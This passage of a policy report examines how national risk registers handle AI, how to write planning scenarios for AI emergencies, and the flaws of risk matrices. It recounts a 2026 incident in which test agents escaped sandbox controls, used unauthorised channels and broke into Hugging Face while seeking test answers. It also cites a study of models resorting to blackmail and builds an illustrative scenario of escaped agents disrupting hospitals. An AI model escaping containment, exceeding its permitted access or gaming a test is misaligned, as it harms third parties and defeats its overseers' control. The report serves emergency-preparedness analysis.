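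| Loss of control | In none of the risk titles | Not in the description of the risk | In none of the nine themes |
| Scoring | The OECD describes a scoring grid only for the separate emergency assessment | No public scores | Five-point scales for scenarios, with no AI theme to score |
| Who is responsible | Department of the Taoiseach runs the assessment | DPMC coordinates work on the risk | NCTV commissions the analysis |

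Ireland and the Netherlands also take part in risk assessment at the EU level. Irish officials follow European Commission guidance when they prepare the emergency assessment, which they also use to report to the EU. In its Preparedness Union Strategy of 2025, the Commission promised a risk and threat assessment for the whole EU. If the Commission builds that assessment from what member states already report, it could easily miss Ireland's concern about AI, because Ireland put AI in the other document, not the emergency assessment.

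### The United States: AI as a possible catastrophe

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, prompted by the possibility of disasters that could threaten human survival. In the assessment that followed, RAND (2024) explains that the Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate a study of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. A global catastrophic risk could do severe harm across much of the world, and an existential risk could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

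The Department of Homeland Security's science directorate and FEMA asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for the department, to support the work. The Center assessed six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. AI was therefore a separate hazard on a list much shorter than any of the national registers.

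Such hazards look much more likely over 30 years than over the five years the UK uses in its assessment. A disaster with a 0.2% chance of happening in any one year has about a 1% chance of happening over five years and about a 6% chance over 30. For AI the difference could be even greater, because the systems are changing and the annual chance in the 2040s may be very different from today's. However, a 30-year assessment of six global hazards is of little use to an official deciding how many rescue teams to keep ready next winter.

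The United States has also begun work on a national risk register. President Trump ordered it on 18 March 2025 in *Executive Order 14239* (2025), which is based on the view that state and local governments, and even individuals, are best placed to own and manage preparedness. The order also introduces a National Resilience Strategy and covers cyber attacks, weather and other hazards to infrastructure, according to *President Trump Issues Executive Order Calling on State and Local Governments* by the lawyer Michael Rubin (2025). BillTrack50's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, a machine-written summary from a service that tracks legislation, gives deadlines of 90 days for the strategy and 240 days, or mid-November 2025, for the register.

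The administration does not appear to have published a register by October 2026. Officials may have missed the deadline, or they may have finished a classified version, as the British do before they publish theirs. The country's officials commissioned a study of AI as a possible global catastrophe, but without a public register, outsiders cannot see whether AI is listed or whether the study affected ordinary emergency planning.

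### Why registers omit the largest risks

Lists of hazards like the American one are rare in national risk assessments. In a paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson examined five national assessments and found that each appeared to include few, if any, global catastrophic or existential risks. They report that Kohler's 2023 analysis of nine assessments found a similar pattern. These samples are small, and researchers can only review what governments disclose. But the two reviews agree, and the public lists from Ireland and New Zealand give little reason to think that AI has changed the pattern.

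Boyd and Wilson attribute part of the omission to assumptions that governments seldom explain or justify. One is the time horizon, since a short one makes a slow-growing risk look small. Another is the discount rate, which sets how much officials mark down future harm. At 3% a year, a disaster 25 years away counts for a little under half as much as the same disaster today. The choice of scenario also matters, because a typical case and a worst case of the same risk can rank very differently. So does the decision rule, such as whether officials rank risks by average expected harm or by the worst harm they can imagine.

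All four of these choices affect how a government lists AI, and officials make most of them before anyone discusses AI. A government that looks five years ahead and plans for a moderately bad case will mostly find fraud, disinformation and cyber attacks, because it can already observe those AI harms. One that looks 30 years ahead and ranks risks by their worst outcome is far more likely to consider loss of control, even if the experts in both governments agree completely about the technology.

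A government that cannot prevent a catastrophe may still be able to prepare for some of its consequences, such as the loss of imported food, fuel or medicines. There are still reasonable arguments for leaving the largest risks out of a register. Registers exist to help people prepare, and a small country can do little on its own about a supervolcano or a nuclear war between other states. Officials may also worry that extreme scenarios will draw attention and money away from floods and power cuts, which happen regularly. These arguments are weaker for AI, because an AI emergency need not be global. If an AI system disrupted one country's payment network for a week, that would be a national emergency of the kind registers are designed to cover.

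Naming AI in a list does not fill this gap. Ireland has gone further than New Zealand or the Netherlands in listing AI by name, yet the harms reported from its 2023 edition would be familiar to a labour ministry or an election regulator. An emergency planner preparing for an AI system that nobody could switch off would find the Dutch scenario of an attack on a cloud provider more useful, although it was not written with AI in mind.

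## Writing a planning scenario for an AI emergency

Before anyone can plan for an AI emergency, an official has to write a scenario that sets out what starts the emergency, who or what causes it, how far it spreads, how long it lasts, how people notice it and which services fail. The official also has to decide which outcomes are too extreme to plan for. There were almost no real events to base these decisions on until the summer of 2026, but there has been at least one since July.

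### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber security skills of several of its models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and they communicated through channels that OpenAI had not authorised. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The agents also got into the systems of other organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

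OpenAI had not told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

Before the July incident, researchers had seen models misbehave mostly in staged settings. The House of Lords Library cites a study in which models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information inside a fictional company. The July incident involved real computers that belonged to someone else. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in it on 21 July, a week after the UK published its 2026 register, so the register could not have covered it.

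Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself. It asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse only what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical findings, dates the start of the behaviour to May, so the outside analysts did not examine most of the period in which it developed. The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The incident shows that agents can leave a test and break into a company without anyone intending it, but not how often this would happen or whether the models people use every day would do the same. It was also far from a national emergency, so a drafter has to explain how a break-in at a technology company could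 lead to harm on a national scale.

### What each choice changes

The initiating event determines who has the first chance to stop the emergency. If it begins during a developer's test, the developer has that chance, and the government needs to be able to reach the right person there at any hour. If it begins with a faulty update to a model that thousands of organisations already use, their staff will see the trouble first. They need to know which of their services depend on the model, but some may not know, because a supplier can build a model into its product without making this obvious to customers.

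The cause is harder to settle. The UK divides its risks into malicious threats and non-malicious ones such as accidents and natural hazards, and the July incident fits neither group well. Hugging Face suffered a break-in, but there was no criminal to arrest or negotiate with. A planner who assumes a criminal will prepare for a police investigation and a ransom demand, while one who assumes an agent with a badly designed task will want to find whoever is running it and get them to stop it. Responders may not know for days which they are dealing with, so a good scenario leaves the cause unclear at the start.

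Scale affects whether organisations can help each other. A hospital that loses its computers can send patients to the next hospital, unless that one uses the same supplier. Duration matters too, because staff can work from paper more easily for a night than for a month. The UK Government says a water outage that affects hundreds of thousands of customers or lasts for weeks could overwhelm the standard response, and officials might have to consider moving people to areas that still have water. A planner with a two-day scenario would order bottled water and tankers but not plan for evacuation.

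The developer may not be the first to notice an emergency and call the government, as the July incident showed. According to Axios, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes how the company eventually found out what its agents had done. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, the digital keys that give access to a system, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. If a scenario assumes that the developer will call promptly, nobody will plan for the days when the victim knows about the attack but the developer doesn't know that it is responsible.

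Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised this gap with the AI minister in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked which reporting requirements apply to such incidents, whether he thinks they are adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are still sufficient.

The choice of failing services determines which departments have to take part, such as the Treasury for payments or the health department for ambulances. The drafter should also state what the AI system could control when the emergency began, because, as the House of Lords Library notes, the impact of losing control would depend on the system's powers and objectives. An agent that can only write reports is much less dangerous than one that can move money. The drafter should also check whether responders rely on the affected model,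 for example to search computer logs for signs of an intruder.

Finally, a reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely extremes. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, officials in 2014 and 2016 excluded any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. In 2019 the threshold was 1 in 100,000 over one to two years. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI emergency that precisely, so the drafter has to set limits by judgement. The Cabinet Office's entry *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* offers a precedent. In it, a hostile state uses missiles and cyber operations but attacks only infrastructure.

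A sensible limit for AI scenarios is to exclude outcomes in which emergency services could do nothing, such as a permanent loss of human control over the world's computers. Preventing that may be worth a great deal of effort, but a hospital manager could do nothing to prepare for it. A scenario could still include the failure of the first attempt to contain an AI agent, which is unpleasant to plan for but quite plausible, and which responders could do something about.

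### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

A limit set in the wrong place can do a lot of damage, as the UK discovered in 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report, on preparedness, on 18 July 2024. In her *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Baroness Hallett warned that "there will be a next time" and explained that she had published this report ahead of the others because its subject was so urgent.

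The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found five major flaws in how the UK assessed risk, including "too much reliance" on "a single scenario – pandemic influenza". Officials had another scenario for new infectious diseases other than flu, but they had based it on the 2002–2003 SARS outbreak and assumed that such a disease would stay small. The estimated UK death toll in the 2019 assessment was 820,000 for the flu pandemic and 200 for the other disease. Anyone who read the two scenarios together would conclude that only flu could become a pandemic. The department's scientific advisers had been more careful, calling a non-flu outbreak likely but warning that they could not estimate its likelihood or impact beyond that.

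Another flaw was that planners concentrated on "dealing with the impact of the disease" rather than "preventing its spread". The flu scenario was largely unmitigated, meaning it left out what the government might do to slow the disease. Planners therefore treated the illness and deaths as inevitable, and did not build the systems for testing, contact tracing and isolation that might have reduced them. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, only "half" agreed with this criticism. He accepted that officials had not thought enough about stopping a pandemic, but thought it sensible to have a practical plan for when everything else fails.

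Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the secretariat did not realistically have the capacity to write multiple pandemic scenarios. Her objection is fair and applies equally to AI, where there are probably fewer experts to consult. The Inquiry nevertheless wanted several scenarios for each risk, "up to and beyond the reasonable worst case". It also rejected the defence that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. It concluded that another coronavirus outbreak, even on the scale of a pandemic, was foreseeable after SARS and MERS.

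In January 2025, the UK Government (2025) accepted part of what the Inquiry had asked for. It agreed that risk assessment and planning should not rest on one reasonable worst case in isolation, and said its guidance already required departments to write "multiple and varied scenarios". Where versions of a risk need significantly different planning, the classified assessment presents them separately. Officials also promised to state their assumptions about prevention more explicitly, but they kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general response capabilities.

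The change went further for pandemics. The health department began a response plan for respiratory diseases, with others to follow for diseases that spread by mouth, through blood and sex, by contact, or through carriers such as insects. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office said its approach now includes these five routes of transmission. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) also sorts most of the hazards in its first health security risk assessment by route. The assessment includes mitigated scenarios, according to the government's reply.

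Sorting diseases by route of transmission works because the route determines what responders do. Face masks, for example, help against a respiratory virus but not a mosquito-borne one. AI emergencies need a similar division, and the obvious way to sort them is by the response each kind would require.

### Four emergencies with different plans

A single scenario called "AI emergency" would combine at least four events that have little in common for the people responding to them.

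| Emergency | Cause | Likely first sign | What responders need most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided cyber attack | Criminals or a state using AI to work faster or hit more targets | A break-in, or systems failing at the target | The existing cyber response, with less time and perhaps more victims at once |
| AI-aided biological attack | People who used AI to help design or produce a pathogen | Patients with an unusual illness | Disease surveillance, hospital capacity, vaccines and treatments |
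| Failure of one widely used model | A faulty update, a technical fault or a supplier's decision | Unrelated organisations losing a service at the same moment | Ways to work without the model, and its quick return |
| Agents acting without authorisation | AI systems pursuing a task in a way that nobody approved | An intrusion with no clear motive, or an alarm at the developer | Someone who can trace the agents and stop them |

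Responders want a widely used model switched back on as soon as possible when it fails, but they want it switched off when agents are acting without authorisation. A team that had practised only for an outage might press the developer to restore a service that the developer had good reason to shut down.

Not all four need a new scenario, which partly answers Hammond's objection. In a biological attack, AI matters mostly before anyone falls ill. Doctors would treat patients much the same way whether or not the attackers had used a chatbot, so the existing scenarios for disease and biological attack could cover the response, with a note on prevention. An AI-aided cyber attack could be a more severe version of the register's existing cyber scenarios. The failure of a model that many organisations use resembles the register's new "digital resilience failure", which draws on the CrowdStrike outage.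 That scenario would need some changes, since an organisation might find it easier to replace a broken laptop than a model built into its work.

Agents acting without authorisation have no close equivalent in the public register, so that is where a new scenario would add most.

The pandemic also showed that the response to an emergency can itself do harm. In April 2022 a government board pointed out that officials still had no full risk assessment of measures such as lockdown, although lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. Suspending an AI model could have similar side effects on a smaller scale. If hospitals, banks and councils rely on the model, switching it off would cause an outage, and planners should assess beforehand how bad that would be.

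### An illustration: agents acting without authorisation

The following scenario is an unofficial illustration. It starts from the July 2026 incident and adds a victim whose failure would matter nationally.

> A developer outside the UK is testing an unreleased model's cyber security skills with reduced safeguards. Many copies of the model work on the test as agents. For two months, agents have shown signs of getting around their restrictions, but staff have treated each sign as a minor fault. On a Monday, agents reach the internet and look for material to help them complete the test. By Wednesday they have broken into several companies, including a British supplier of patient record software to 40 hospital trusts and three ambulance services in England. The supplier notices the intrusion on Thursday night, assumes that criminals are about to demand a ransom, and takes its software offline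 to protect patients' data. Hospitals switch to paper and cancel most planned operations. Ambulance crews cannot see patients' medical histories. On Friday the supplier blocks the intruders in one part of its network and finds them in another. On Sunday the developer traces the activity to its own test, halts it, and informs the supplier and then the British government. The supplier needs three weeks to check every system that the agents could have reached. Several patients die after delays to their treatment. In a milder variation, the developer acts on the early signs and halts the test before any agent gets out. In a harsher one, it cannot be sure that it has stopped every agent, so it suspends all its models for a week, including one that banks and local councils use every day. The scenario excludes agents that nobody can ever stop, physical attacks, and a hostile state that takes advantage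 of the disruption.

About half of this rests on evidence.

| Part of the illustration | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents in a test with reduced safeguards break into outside companies | Evidence: OpenAI says that this happened in July 2026 |
| The agents are trying to complete the test, and nobody intends harm | Evidence: Fortune reports this from OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Staff miss the signs for two months | Evidence: CyberScoop dates the behaviour to May, and Axios reports missed warnings |
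| The victim acts before the developer knows that it is responsible | Evidence: Willison describes this sequence |
| The victim supplies hospitals and ambulance services | Assumption |
| The supplier takes its software offline, and patients die | Assumption |
| The developer identifies its agents three days after the supplier's alarm | Assumption |
| Recovery takes three weeks | Assumption, although the UK's scenario for a cyber attack on data centres also allows days to weeks |
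| The developer suspends all its models | Assumption |

The evidence mostly covers how the emergency starts, leaving the amount of harm largely to assumption. The most important assumption is the choice of victim. If the agents broke into a payments company instead, hospitals would not need to cancel operations, but the government might have to get cash to people who could not pay for food. A drafter could defend either choice, but much of the preparation for the hospital version, such as rehearsing with paper records, would also help in an ordinary cyber attack.

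Some preparations would be specific to this scenario. The supplier would need a way to ask AI developers whether an intruder is one of their agents, and the developers would need a duty, or at least a habit, of checking quickly. Someone in government would need a contact at each major developer who can halt a test at a weekend. Ministers would need to know in advance who can ask a foreign company to suspend a model, and who would advise them on what else would stop working if it were suspended.

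The scenario includes a milder variation because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised planners for neglecting prevention. This variation shows how much harm the developer could avoid by acting on the early signs, which gives officials a reason to work on monitoring and reporting as well as on paper records. The Inquiry also recommends starting from the country's existing capabilities and calculating how much they reduce the risk. If hospitals could run on paper for three weeks without serious harm, this scenario would be much less frightening, but if they could manage only three days, the plan would have to concentrate on restoring the software.

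### Whether such scenarios are speculation

Some people will object that this is speculation, and that publishing it would frighten the public about events that may never happen. The head of MI5 was wary of the same thing. Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the swine flu response raised a less obvious danger, that readers may take a worst case as a prediction, however often officials tell them not to.

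Officials already extrapolate when they write risk scenarios. For "disease X", the unknown pandemic in its risk register, the UK Government assumes that half the population falls ill, and admits that the real share could be higher or lower. The 2023 register included a cyber attack that shuts down the whole national electricity system, which has never happened in Britain. The Record, a cyber security news site, compares the result to a 2019 blackout in South America. The 2026 edition added lessons from the 2025 power cuts in Spain and Portugal. In each case officials took something that had happened elsewhere, or on a smaller scale, and asked what it would do to the UK. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on its review of the government's method, recommends scenarios as a way to "actively explore uncertainty", so uncertainty is a poor reason not to write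 one for AI.

The comparison is still limited, because pandemic planners have many past outbreaks to study. The best public evidence on agents that act without authorisation is a single case, the Hugging Face incident, which happened in unusual conditions and has been described mostly by the company responsible. The health department had a similar problem when it based its scenario for diseases other than flu on SARS alone. SARS was a real outbreak with good data, yet it led planners to expect only 200 deaths. An AI scenario that copied the Hugging Face incident too closely could also underestimate the harm, because planners would expect an agent that behaves cautiously and does little lasting damage.

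## Scoring AI on a likelihood-impact matrix, and where the scores mislead

After writing a scenario, a department has to score its likelihood and its impact. AI has neither score in the public register because the UK Government treats it as a chronic risk. But cyber attacks and other acute risks that AI makes worse have both scores, and an acute entry for AI agents acting without authorisation would need them too.

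### The UK's two scales

The likelihood bands apply over two years for malicious risks and five years for all others. The UK Government takes the wording in the last column from a yardstick that intelligence analysts use.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Wording on the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Remote chance |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Remote chance |
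| 4 | 5% to 25% | Highly unlikely |
| 5 | Over 25% | Anything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |

The top likelihood score starts at 25%. The government says everything in the assessment is fairly unlikely, so the scale needs most of its detail at the low end. For malicious risks, officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, and turn the result into a percentage.

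Impact also runs from 1 to 5. The government publishes the bands for three of its measures.

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

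Officials score seven dimensions of harm from 0 to 5: human welfare (which includes deaths and casualties), behaviour (which includes public outrage), the economy, essential services, the environment, security, and international relations. The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original.

An AI risk's overall impact rating could depend heavily on how officials combine its seven scores. In 2025 the UK Government wrote only that it combines them. In its 2026 guide, it wrote that the most severe consequences drive the result. Suppose an AI agent stops card payments for a week and nobody dies. Officials might give it 5 for essential services, 4 for the economy, 3 for behaviour, 1 each for human welfare, security and international relations, and 0 for the environment. The average is about 2 ("limited"), while the highest score is 5 ("catastrophic").

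### Scoring a cyber attack on data centres

The new 2026 entry on a cyber attack against data infrastructure is an example of a risk that AI could make worse. Because the attack is malicious, its likelihood is assessed over two years. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government puts that likelihood at 5% to 25%, which scores 4. It allows for up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. All three figures fall in band 3, so the impact is "moderate".

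The wording is more confusing than the numbers. Infosecurity Magazine gives the likelihood as "highly unlikely", which matches the yardstick. But in its guide to the same edition, the UK Government labels the 5% to 25% band "High" when it discusses pandemics. The Business Continuity Institute's article *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) accordingly describes a pandemic and a water supply failure as having a high likelihood.

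A 10% chance is "high" compared with most other risks in the register and "highly unlikely" compared with everyday events, so both labels are reasonable. But a hospital manager may put the entry aside after reading "highly unlikely" and ask for money after reading "high". Anyone who quotes a score for an AI risk should therefore give the percentage and the number of years it covers.

Another new entry, on digital resilience failure, has a much less precise score. Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. That covers three bands on each scale, or nine of the 25 boxes on the matrix. Such a wide range doesn't help much in choosing between this risk and another, but it probably reflects what officials know, and a realistic score for an AI emergency might be just as wide.

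### How much a band can hide

The top of each likelihood band is about five times the top of the band below it, and the bands for deaths widen at about the same rate. Two risks in the same box can therefore have very different expected deaths. Expected deaths are the chance multiplied by the number of deaths, which gives the average toll if the same situation arose many times. A 5% chance of 41 deaths and a 25% chance of 200 deaths both get the same scores as the data centre attack, but the expected deaths are about 2 for the first and 50 for the second.

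The UK has so far approached AI by asking how it changes the risks already in the register. The width of the likelihood bands weakens this approach, because a department can do what the government asks, find that AI has made an attack much more likely, and still publish the same score. If AI raised the chance of the data centre attack from 6% to 12%, or even to 24%, the score would stay at 4. If the true estimates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across a band whose top is five times its bottom, a doubling leaves the score unchanged a little more than half the time.

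Averaging can also hide changes. The UK Government plots cyber attacks on infrastructure, like other sensitive risks, only as a group average. The Record pointed out that an attack on the electricity transmission system, which is in this group, could be catastrophic. If a group contains four attacks with impact scores of 5, 3, 2 and 2, its average is 3, and a reader of the public matrix sees a moderate risk.

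The bands at the ends of the scales are worse because they are open-ended. Deaths above 1,000 all score 5, so an emergency that kills 1,500 people has the same impact score as one that kills 5 million. This matters a lot for AI, because much of the disagreement is about whether the worst outcomes would resemble a bad cyber attack or something far larger. It hardly matters for floods, since a British flood that killed millions is very hard to imagine. On the likelihood scale, every chance below 0.2% scores 1. A 0.01% chance of 1,500 deaths and a 0.1% chance of 5 million deaths therefore fall in the same cell of the matrix, although the expected deaths are 0.15 for the first and 5,000 for the second, more than 30,000 times as many.

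In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox describes how a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which he calls "range compression." He calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. A matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox showed that this problem is most serious when the more harmful events are less likely, and that following the ratings can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. National registers contain many such risks because small emergencies are more common than large ones.

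Cox also proposed a minimum standard for colour-coded matrices, that every red risk should be larger than every green one. If size means likelihood multiplied by harm, no box in the lowest likelihood band can be red, because that band includes chances close to zero. A loss-of-control scenario with a likelihood score of 1 could then never be red, whatever the death toll. It might be sensible for officials to colour it red anyway because the harm would be so great, but readers could then no longer assume that a red risk was larger than the green ones.

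### What happens when people multiply the scores

The UK Government plots each risk's likelihood and impact scores but does not publish their product. Many organisations multiply such scores to rank risks, and anyone with the public register can do the same. The resulting ranking can put two risks in the wrong order.

| | First risk | Second risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 26% | 4.9% |
| Deaths if it happens | 45 | 900 |
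| Likelihood score × impact score | 5 × 3 = 15 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Expected deaths | About 12 | About 44 |

The first risk ranks higher even though the second has almost four times as many expected deaths. Part of the problem is that the scores behave like logarithms, with each step up the scale meaning roughly five times as much likelihood or harm, so it makes more sense to add them than to multiply them. But adding gives 8 and 7, which is still the wrong order, because the scores don't show that the first risk is just above the bottom of both its bands while the second is near the top of both of its own.

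Adding the two scores does at least give a rough test of when to trust the matrix. A risk can lie anywhere within a fivefold band on each scale, so the total can be misleading by a factor of up to 25, or two steps. If one risk's total is at least two higher than another's, it has more expected deaths. If the gap is smaller, the order may be wrong.

This test works only for bands with fixed lower and upper limits about a factor of five apart. The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit and the highest impact band has no upper limit, and the most extreme AI scenarios would fall into both. A 30% chance of 300 deaths scores 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact, a total of 9, and has 90 expected deaths. A 0.1% chance of 5 million deaths scores 1 and 5, a total of 6, but has 5,000 expected deaths.

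Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel found further problems when they reviewed 30 papers on risk matrices in the oil and gas industry for *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014). One is that some organisations use 5 for the worst category and others use 1, which can reverse a ranking. When 5 is worst, the data centre attack scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, which multiply to 12. A risk with scores of 5 and 2 gets 10, so the attack ranks as worse. When 1 is worst, the attack's scores become 2 and 3, which multiply to 6, and the other risk's become 1 and 4, which multiply to 4. A lower product now means a worse risk, so the attack ranks second.

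Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also warn that people avoid the ends of a scale. An official who has no idea how likely an AI emergency is may well write 3, which looks the same on the matrix as a 3 for flooding based on a century of river records. They conclude that these faults are built into risk matrices, and recommend replacing them with decision analysis, which works directly with probabilities and consequences. That is good advice for an oil company choosing between two well designs, where engineers have reasonable data. It helps less with AI, because a department would still have to estimate the probability without comparable data.

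### Whose estimate, and over how many years

A department might ask three experts for the chance that AI agents acting without authorisation cause a national emergency within five years, and get answers of 0.1%, 3% and 30%. These fall in bands 1, 3 and 5. The median is 3%, which scores 3, and the mean is 11%, which scores 4. If the department uses the mean, one expert's opinion decides the score, because the 30% estimate accounts for nearly all of it.

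Either average can mislead. If the 30% expert knows something the others don't, the median discards that knowledge, but if that expert tends to exaggerate, the mean inflates the score that planners use. It is more useful to know that the estimates differ by a factor of 300, which a single dot on a matrix cannot show. The UK Government gives its scores a confidence rating and, on the page for each risk, draws lines from the dot to show the uncertainty. But the combined matrix, where readers compare risks, shows only the dots.

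The time period is just as important. Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that the yearly chance of an AI emergency is 0.1% now and doubles every year. The doubling would have to stop in the tenth year, when the chance would reach 51%.

| Period | Chance of at least one emergency | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.3% | 2 |
| Five years | 3% | 3 |
| Ten years | 72% | 5 |

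Officials who agree on the probability for each year would still rate the risk a remote possibility over two years and probable over ten. The government can answer that it now reassesses risks as often as it needs to, so the score would rise soon enough. That works for preparations that take a few months, but less well for those that take years, such as replacing hospital software, because there may be too little time left once the score is high enough to justify the work. The Royal Academy of Engineering warns that, in risk assessment generally, short timescales can discourage long-term work to reduce risks and can miss emerging ones.

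The use of two periods also distorts ordinary comparisons. If a cyber attack and a storm each have a 2% chance of happening in any year, the attack has a chance of about 4% over the two years officials count for it, and scores 3. The storm has a chance of nearly 10% over its five years, and scores 4. The UK Government describes its scale as a way to make like-for-like comparisons between malicious and non-malicious risks, but here the storm scores higher only because officials count more years. Comparing editions is risky for the same reason. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, the 2019 method used the same percentage bands for the chance of an event within a single year, so the storm would have scored 3.

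This makes it hard to score an AI system that acts by itself, because officials would first have to decide whether it is malicious. AI changes as quickly as malicious threats do, which is an argument for using the two-year period. But the method for malicious risks starts with the attacker's intent, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass a test. If officials enter "no intent", the likelihood may come out close to zero, although the agents had the capability and the targets were vulnerable. If they treat the case as an accident, they must use the five-year period and need a rate of past accidents. With the yearly chances in the table, the choice of category alone would move the score from 2 to 3.

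### The scenario decides much of the score

A register scores a specific scenario, not the whole subject, though a short title like "pandemic" can make this easy to forget. The 2026 register gives a pandemic a 5% to 25% likelihood over five years. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) also uses reasonable worst cases and looks five years ahead, but it puts the chance of a pandemic caused by influenza or a new coronavirus above 25%, according to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*.

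The register's scenario has up to half the population falling ill. If the health assessment describes a milder pandemic, which would be more likely, both figures could be right. An official who quotes either figure without its scenario will still cause confusion.

This applies even more to AI. Agents have already escaped a test and broken into a company, so another break-in of that kind within five years seems likely, and might score 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact. A break-in that forces 40 hospital trusts to go back to paper records is much less likely and much more harmful. One that kills tens of thousands of people would be even less likely. All three could appear under the title "AI agents acting without authorisation", so whoever writes the scenario largely chooses where it falls on the matrix. That person usually works for the department that scores it. Expert panels are supposed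 to correct any bias, but with AI they too would have little evidence.

Dividing AI into several scenarios makes sense for planning but creates a problem for scoring. Suppose officials write four AI scenarios and give each a 4% chance, which scores 3 for likelihood. If the scenarios are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 15%, which would score 4, but no entry shows that figure. The Royal Academy of Engineering noticed this effect in the 2019 assessment, where a single worst case could mask the cumulative risk from its many possible variations.

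The scores can also mislead when several events happen at once. According to an official guide to an earlier version of the method, published as evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the assessment scores only single events. It names other risks that might happen at the same time but does not score the combination. A fault in one AI model could disrupt hospitals, banks and councils in the same week, and a planner could not work out the combined harm from three moderate scores. The 2026 register includes eight linked scenarios, so officials may have relaxed this rule since.

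### Scoring preparedness in place of likelihood

The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the 2019 method for the Cabinet Office and consulted more than 130 people who worked on the assessment or used it. It found that the likelihood scores were most reliable for risks with a long history and much less reliable for malicious risks, which change quickly. Events that have never happened were especially hard to score. All of these difficulties apply to scoring an AI emergency.

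The Academy therefore proposed a matrix that would keep impact but replace likelihood with preparedness, meaning how well the country could cope with the consequences. Officials would first explore a range of scenarios for each risk and assess the harm. Departments would then work together to assess preparedness for consequences shared across risks, while the department that owns each risk would lead on assessing preparedness for the consequences specific to it. Risks with high impact and low preparedness would get attention first. The Academy tried the idea out on a flood, with participants from the environment department and the Environment Agency.

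A preparedness score has a clear advantage for AI, because officials can find out how prepared they are without predicting anything. They can check whether someone in government could reach each major developer on a Sunday, and hospitals can test how long they could work on paper. The score would also reflect improvements the government makes. Setting up a way to contact developers would move the risk on the matrix, whereas the likelihood of an AI emergency may keep rising whatever a British department does.

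The Academy acknowledges that likelihood is still useful for natural hazards, which have good records, and for emergencies whose response takes a long time to build up. It also acknowledges that ministers might cut funding for a risk because the country was well prepared for it, and then find that it no longer was. Another difficulty is that the proposal applies to any risk with a likelihood above zero, which excludes very little. The UK is presumably unprepared for both a large asteroid and a loss of control of AI, so both would end up in the same corner of the matrix, and a minister would immediately ask which was more likely. Bands for preparedness could also hide as much as bands for deaths do.

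It would be more practical to keep a rough likelihood as a filter and add preparedness alongside it. The Royal Academy of Engineering mentioned that the new matrix could show likelihood, but did not investigate this. The government adopted many of the Academy's 13 recommendations in the 2021–22 assessment. Paul Taylor, an Academy trustee, welcomed the progress in *Academy comments on government response to COVID inquiry module*. But the 2026 register still plots likelihood against impact.

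### Whether the matrix is only for sorting

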